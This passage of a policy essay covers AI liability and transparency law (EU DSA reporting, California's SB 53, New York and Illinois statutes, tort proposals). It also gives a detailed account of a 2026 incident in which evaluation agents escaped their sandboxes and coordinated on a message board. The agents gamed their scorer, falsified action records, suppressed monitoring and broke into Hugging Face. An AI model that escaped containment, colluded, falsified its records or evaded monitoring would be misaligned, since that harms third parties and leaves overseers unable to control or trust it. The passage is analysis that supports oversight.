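Besides the value of their shares, managers can lose their careers and, in some cases, their freedom. The certificates that Zuckerberg had to sign were an attempt to use this. Shareholders also sued Meta's directors, alleging that the company had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg out of the case, and the suit settled for $190 million in 2025. TechFreedom worries that "staggering personal liability" would scare people away from founding or leading startups. That is a real concern for ordinary businesses, but a weaker objection where one mistake could kill thousands of people.

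In the worst case, AI executives would die too, and bankruptcy cannot limit that loss. This is probably the strongest reason to expect some care from them. But an executive's own life is a tiny part of what would be lost. An executive who valued their life at $1 billion would count a 0.1% chance of death as a $1 million cost, which is small beside the fortune a leading AI company can bring its founders. Executives may also think that the danger is much lower than 0.1%, or that a rival will take the same risk anyway and that holding back would therefore save nobody.

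The best argument for modest fines is that they show companies what the law requires. When a law requires "reasonable" care, neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly what that means until a few cases have been decided. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American ruling about a tugboat that lacked a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court held the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The ruling showed other owners that they needed radios. The fine on X similarly showed the company what the law required of its badges and data, and led to a plan that regulators could check. If a first fine proves too small, the next can be larger. The FTC's majority said they could argue for more than $5 billion if Facebook offended again.

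Regulators can learn from the many cases of harm on social media platforms and of everyday AI harm, such as fraud or bad advice from a chatbot, but not from a string of one-off catastrophes. The FTC's inability to punish a first deception would make no sense in a law meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

Regulators can avoid the problem by fining companies for careless conduct before any disaster occurs. If the law requires the $1 billion safety measure described earlier, and a company that skips it has a 50% chance of being caught, any fine above $2 billion makes skipping it cost more on average than complying. A company worth $100 billion can pay that, and the amount does not depend on anyone's estimate of a $10 trillion disaster. Some scholars would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses, and the penalties California is seeking from OpenAI likewise concern an incident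 that fell short of catastrophe. A fine for skipping a precaution still requires lawmakers to know which precautions work, and it deters only if someone outside the company can find out that it skipped one.

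## Transparency reports, from the EU's platform law to US state laws on frontier AI

Regulators mostly rely on a company's own documents to find out whether it took a precaution. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large social platforms to publish such documents, and California has required them from the biggest AI developers since January 2026.

### What platforms publish in Europe

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must state whether the post broke the law or only the platform's own terms, and whether it used software to find the post or make the decision. It then sends a copy, without personal details, to the European Commission's public database. Platforms also publish regular reports with overall figures, such as how many complaints they received and how accurate their automated systems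 were. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to give more detail.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 for *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. By then the Commission had introduced standard templates for the reports, so the researchers could compare them with the database by computer. The two sources should agree, but they often differed widely. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, while the database held about 170,000. The database contained 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed reports of illegal content, while Snapchat's own report listed 2,961. X submitted nothing on 52 days, and its typical statement arrived a month after the decision.

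Some of the published figures are not very informative. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 99% but a recall (the share of rule-breaking items it catches) of 0.15%. These figures can both be true, because if 1% of posts break the rules, a system that flags nothing is still right 99% of the time. YouTube's recall for advertisements was almost 100%, so the low figure for users' content may come from an odd method of calculation rather than a useless system. Facebook reported a recall of 52%.

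*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions around the 2024 European Parliament election to see whether platforms had moderated differently because of it. Even with this many records, the researchers could not tell whether platforms had left out details or whether the database's design hid any change.

### Risk assessments, audits and crisis powers

The DSA also has rules that apply before harm occurs. Under Article 34, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and damage to health, children and well-being. Article 35 then requires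 the companies to reduce the risks they find, but they don't need anyone's permission to launch a feature.

Under Article 36, if a crisis seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can order a platform to examine its own part in the threat and take measures against it, for up to three months at first. European law thus already provides for sudden, large-scale harm on social media, though the platform chooses the measures.

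The yearly assessments are hard to compare because regulators have not prescribed a method. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), each platform reports risk in its own way, except Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner. A company can also leave out the risk that matters most, as X did by never mentioning Grok in its reports. Still, regulators can use a company's series of reports as evidence against it, as the Commission did in its case against Meta over scam advertisements.

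Article 37 also requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year and to act on the auditor's recommendations if the result is not positive. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four audit reports from the first round, which the accounting firms EY and KPMG wrote about YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used a standard that grew out of financial auditing, in which auditors inspect documents, interview managers and confirm that a control exists. That method works for a ledger, but a recommendation algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data, so what auditors find one day may no longer be true a week later.

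One rule bans advertising based on profiles of users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be children. EY stated that YouTube distinguished adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures or method. For Meta, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had typed in, and both companies passed. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence to confirm that TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion on those controls. If admitting the limits of a test leads to a worse result, auditors and their clients have a reason to test less.

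Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors measure a platform's behaviour directly by creating simulated users, such as an account that behaves like a 14-year-old's, and recording which advertisements they receive. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

### California's SB 53, clause by clause

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". In September 2025 Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, which was less strict than SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

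AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's full text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties. Smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

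A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those steps before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside testers, protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model gets around human oversight during internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could satisfy the item on outside testers by stating publicly that it does not use them.

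When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

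The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 people. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere and falls in a company's share price.

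The words "single incident" exclude diffuse harm, however large the total. The definition also depends on the size of the damage, regardless of whether it can be repaired. A cyberattack that wrecked $2 billion of replaceable factory equipment would meet it, but an accident that killed 40 people would not.

The law defines four kinds of **critical safety incident**. A frontier developer must report any such incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

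| What happens | When it becomes reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | If this results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | When it causes harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | If this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it |

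Only the last of these can cover a near miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without physically hurting anyone, and the incident triggered no duty to report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

The rule on stolen weights is the oddest of the four. The theft is the irreversible step, but the duty to report it begins only after someone has died or been hurt, which may happen months later or in another country.

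**Whistleblowers.** Since companies write their own transparency documents, their staff may be the only people who can tell whether the documents are true. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence an employee who warns the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

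In California, a large developer that fails to publish or report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. This cap doesn't rise with the company's size, unlike the EU's cap of 6% of turnover, which would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. In the earlier example of a skipped safety measure, only a fine above $2 billion would deter the company, so the attorney general would have to prove more than 2,000 separate violations.

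### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours so that state authorities can respond promptly, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. The shorter deadline could help officials contain a cyberattack that is still under way. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

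Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the versions of California's bill, shows that one draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. The delay would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

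The European audits suggest that Illinois should worry about auditors who only confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models. Such auditors will learn little about whether the tests would find a dangerous ability. Finding that out requires rerunning some of the tests or trying new ones. Few firms can do that at present, and those that can may depend on the developers for access and income.

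### Learning about a disaster that has not happened

If an official checks 10,000 randomly chosen removals and finds 200 mistakes, the error rate for all removals is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. If the platform then changes its software, a second sample will show whether the rate fell.

Catastrophes provide no such sample. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10. With p at 26%, this is about 5%, so a decade without a catastrophe rules out only yearly risks above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take roughly 300 years without one. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months.

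This is the main argument for making AI companies disclose test results, the state of their safeguards, and near misses rather than harm. Engineers in other industries already use this kind of evidence. For example, they estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown, which almost never happens, from how often pumps and valves fail. If a pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, both fail together once in 10,000 times, provided the failures are independent. An AI developer could similarly record how often its monitors miss a forbidden action and how often its containment fails. But independence is much harder to assume here, because a model that gets past one safeguard may use the same method on the next.

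Europe's experience shows that frequent harm produces plenty of records, but regulators learn from them only if they measure the right thing. Platforms count what they removed, and removals can rise because users are posting more illegal material or because the platform is looking harder for it. To estimate the harm that remains, someone would have to sample what users see. European regulators have more data than AI regulators are likely to have, yet it did not settle whether platforms changed their moderation for an election.

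SB 53 provides some of the evidence needed when the harm is a rare catastrophe. It covers tests fairly well, though the developer designs them and publishes only summaries. It mostly leaves out near misses. For safeguards, the public can read the developer's framework, which is useful only if readers can see when its promises change.

AI developers often revise their safety frameworks without disclosing what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether each developer's own account of a revision disclosed the material changes. Under a strict standard, which requires the account to reveal both the change and its direction, 64% of material changes went undisclosed. Under a lenient standard,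 which accepts a mention of the general topic, 30% did. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu alone reviewed it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most of Zhu's corrections to the coding of disclosures made developers look slightly more open. Showing what changed in a framework would also take developers little work. SB 53 already requires a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but not to list what it changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of recent revisions to its main safety policy that show every altered word, and a law could require all developers to do the same.

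### "Trust but verify" and its critics

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious danger if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by making companies produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies choose their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

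The argument is strong where nobody yet knows which precautions work. Regulators writing a licensing rule in 2023 would have had to guess at the abilities of models that could run for hours and work in large groups. A wrong guess can reduce safety as well as waste money, because staff who spend their time on an obsolete test aren't looking for the current danger. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may become outdated, so the law requires a yearly review of its main definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

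Companies' published promises can also have effects before any regulator acts. Journalists and rival laboratories can compare them, insurers can ask about them, and employees can cite them in internal arguments. New York and Illinois have already built on California's law.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to develop better ways of testing models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Several people who worked on their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the earlier California report, is now at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and another contributor joined the state's Office of Emergency Services.

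Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued against relying on disclosure in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It found that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, no minimum standard for those commitments and no power to act in an emergency. If a company discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law would require it to reduce the risk only if its own framework promised to do so, and the company could drop that promise by publishing a new framework. To support its case, the group also quotes the California report that led to the law, in which experts warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco companies.

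Outside audits would address the first of these complaints without giving up on learning from disclosure. The critics are right that the "verify" half of the law is weak, because the text of SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. More disclosure would not address the complaints about minimum standards and emergency powers, which concern who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, the company decides. If its framework allowed it, a company could truthfully state that its new model might help someone build a biological weapon, release the model anyway, and still comply with the law.

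For most platform harms, that division of labour is tolerable. If a company publishes bad news and carries on, legislators can respond next year, and the damage in the meantime is limited. For an irreversible catastrophe, the evidence has to arrive in time and somebody has to be able to act on it at once. The EU gave the Commission its crisis powers over platforms in advance. A similar emergency power over AI would impose little burden in years when nobody used it, and it would not require lawmakers to choose the right safety test today. Officials could still do harm by using it on a false alarm, so it would need a clear trigger and a quick appeal.

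The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess how the laws affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. The first public dispute over SB 53 gives some idea of how enforcement might go.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. It promised to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with particular safeguards at each tier. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four dangers.

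OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's answer is plausible for hacking, because the company published a serious assessment of that risk under another name. The answer is weaker for loss of control, if the Midas Project has described the older framework correctly. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would leave the question of whether it published enough of the results. If it never assigned them, it broke a promise that the law obliged it to keep. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but without SB 53 the promise would not have been binding. The Midas Project's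 founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Neither he nor OpenAI's users can sue for the penalty. If the attorney general sued and won on all three releases, with each counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

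## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and California's response

SB 53's reporting rules had already faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The break-in injured nobody and did modest damage, but about 700 agents took part without being told to by OpenAI.

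### The attack and its discovery

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its newest models could hack by giving practice problems to tens of thousands of agents. Each agent ran in a "sandbox", a sealed environment that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

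The fullest independent account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that some of the practice problems were faulty and had no solution. Agents working on these problems looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many worked together to fool the software that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

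The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because of what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They also expected the software to check how they had reached each answer when scoring it, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

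The attack lasted about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own agents. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

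Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company can replace stolen credentials within hours, but it can't make a copied dataset secret again. The loss was still small, but the incident was a near miss because the same agents could have spent those two and a half days in the systems of a hospital or a power company.

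OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26. The company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the attack.

### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

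That is plainly right for three of the four kinds of incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), because they require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has suggested that the damage at Hugging Face came close to any of these.

The remaining clause, on models that use deception to get around a developer's controls or monitoring, is harder to apply. It requires a material increase in catastrophic risk and excludes tests meant to provoke such deception. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of those records to show a different command from the one they had run. KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI.

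The state could still defend its conclusion in two ways. First, in the cases METR saw, when the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people, and a scorer may not count as a developer's "monitoring". Second, the falsified entries were small trials, so it is debatable whether they showed a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and several hundred agents had just carried one out. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its findings about the records.

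The gap in the law was partly deliberate. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" to meet opponents' objections. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A rule could exclude trivial incidents such as failed logins, from which the office would learn little, and still cover agents that escape a test and break into another company.

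State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of the controls on it, demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. No one would have had to be hurt first, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen. The governor's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

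On August 21 OpenAI called for changes to the law, the first major AI company to do so, according to The Next Web. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation. These incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information.

The word "could" would be an improvement, because it would cover an attack that the target blocked. But the proposal covers only attacks on third parties. According to the state's complaint, agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The proposal would not cover that, though an agent that controls its developer's computers may be more dangerous than one that reads another company's files. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of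 developers' internal security controls.

SB 53 covers models in training more than OpenAI's request suggests, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and internal use. The July incident fell outside the law mainly because it did not meet the requirement for serious harm, rather than because of its timing. OpenAI made the request ten days before the end of California's legislative session, and it is unclear whether legislators have amended the law since.

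### The state's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that he had also served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September. On November 16 he filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company under two laws much older than SB 53, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance.

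The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it knew its safeguards could not contain them. The state's strongest evidence may be that OpenAI admitted to investigators, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

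If those figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. The figures don't show how serious the other 50 or so were, because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a government database could each count as one incident. But the complaint describes some serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, which would explain why the state can't say more about the other incidents.

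Public nuisance law, which California adopted in 1872, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a factory fouling a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The law suits a near miss unusually well because a judge can order someone to end a continuing danger before it injures anyone. It is less clear that the danger is continuing, because OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better, restricted their internet access and added monitoring.

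The state can collect up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Reaching $1 billion would take at least 400,000 violations, or 200,000 if a court found both defendants liable for every one. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000.

Courts can count violations in other ways. In 2020 a San Diego judge counted about 275,000 individual pieces of misleading marketing for Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants as violations and imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million. A court could likewise count each time a Californian saw a misleading claim about OpenAI's safety. That would bring the penalties much closer to $1 billion, but the state would have to prove that the claims were misleading. Even $1 billion would be 0.2% of the $500 billion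 at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025.

Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It would be difficult to calculate how much a company earned by testing a model carelessly. OpenAI may have saved some money on security or released the model a few weeks earlier.

The court orders are likely to matter more than any of these sums. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Such an order could require particular safeguards before OpenAI runs another test, so a lawsuit about past conduct would create a preventive rule for one company. The FTC obtained a similar order against Facebook in 2019, and Facebook's record under an earlier order shows that these orders depend heavily on enforcement. In California, deliberately violating this kind of order carries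 a penalty of up to $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. A judge can also hold the company in contempt, which is probably the greater threat.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

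Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. These failures are a weak legal defence for OpenAI, for the same reason that the tugboat owner could not excuse a missing radio by pointing to other tugs without one. They are a better argument about policy, because a court order would bind only OpenAI and leave its competitors free to go on testing as before.

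### How the facts came out

The public first heard of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to announce it. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools for analysing an intrusion, and many potential victims have nothing comparable. According to Mission Local, a September Reuters report tied OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Voluntary disclosure therefore gave the public some information quickly but left out an unknown amount.

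The outside investigation produced far more detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, many of which were missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data, and METR praised its openness. METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

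OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on the limits of the investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13, although the behaviour had begun in May and agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR said the report noted every important removal. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

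These limits excluded much of what a regulator would need to know. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants investigations to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, work that could take weeks or months. When a plane crashes in the United States, federal investigators don't need the airline's invitation, and the airline can't exclude its maintenance from their inquiry.

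The state's legal powers have worked more slowly, but they led OpenAI to disclose the figure of more than 80 incidents in its answers to the attorney general. That figure had not appeared in the company's reports or METR's. A trial could also bring out internal messages about who knew what in May and June. But by early December the suit was less than three weeks old and had not yet changed how anyone tests a model.

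Lawsuits can also make voluntary disclosure less attractive. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other AI companies will notice that OpenAI's disclosures became evidence against it. Ramakrishnan predicted that liability would discourage disclosure in this way. A legal duty to report near misses would reduce the problem, because keeping quiet would then also be illegal.

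### Warning of a takeover, or a failure of containment

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The fear is that AI systems could one day take control from people, and that more capable agents would hide their preparations better than these did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", read the incident as a containment failure that known precautions could have prevented.

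There is good evidence that ordinary precautions would have helped. OpenAI had weeks of warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Security specialists also found significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). California's case depends on much the same view, since its complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

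Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company without being instructed to. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model's aims match its developer's) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. METR found that to gain information for the group, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. By working together, the agents also reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

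The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and they tried to falsify records for that purpose. None of this shows that they wanted power. However, METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A takeover also would not have to begin with a desire for power. An agent that breaks into a company to get a test score might seize something more important for an equally trivial reason.

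Cotra's suggestion that there may be no further warning is harder to assess. Companies and investigators have uncovered many more incidents since July, so the warnings have not stopped yet. If they become rarer, it will be difficult to tell whether containment has improved or agents have become better at concealment. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated falsification in the records it examined, because such falsification would be harder to detect.

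Both sides of this dispute could support much of the same regulation. If known precautions would have prevented the attack, several leading companies failed to take them within a few months of one another, which is a reason to make them compulsory. If the attack was an early sign of something worse, isolation and monitoring are still worth having, but they may stop working as models improve. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies can safely keep building stronger models after fixing their test environments.

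The harm also came before any release that would trigger a product rule, such as SB 53's duty to publish risk assessments. The agents ran on several models, mainly one that OpenAI had not released. A regulator who inspected only OpenAI's products would have found the guardrails in place, because the company had removed them only for the test.

This complicates the case for rules that apply before harm occurs, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is one of the precautions such rules would require. Biologists face a similar problem when they study dangerous germs. The United States registers and inspects the laboratories that handle the most dangerous ones, whether or not the work leads to a product. A rule for AI could likewise set standards for isolating and monitoring tests. But biologists usually know which germ they are handling, while an AI developer has to decide how strong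 the containment should be before the test shows what the model can do.

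## Proposals to charge AI companies for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that American law mostly let developers choose their own safeguards and charge them for the risk they take. Developers would owe damages for harm their AI systems cause, even if they had been careful, and would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk.

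### Liability without fault, and compulsory insurance

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence. Weil thinks few victims of an AI system could do this, because nobody yet knows which precautions make a highly capable system safe. Courts also ask narrow questions about negligence. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether a company should have built a model at all.

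For some activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite, the law already makes companies pay for any injuries they cause, however careful they were. Courts could extend this rule to training and deploying frontier models, though Weil doubts they will without legislation.

Under the insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover required. The developer could deploy the model only if it found a policy it could afford or had enough spare capital to cover the risk itself. A chief executive who dismissed the danger would still have to persuade an underwriter, who loses money by underestimating the risk. Weil accepts that this requirement makes his plan partly a rule that applies before harm occurs.

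### Why the charge falls on the near miss

These two measures work only for harm that someone can pay for. Weil said in the interview that the largest insurance policies covered about $10 billion. A developer would be unable to pay the damages from a much larger disaster, so Weil proposes charging it earlier, after a smaller failure, while it can still pay.

Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

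The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

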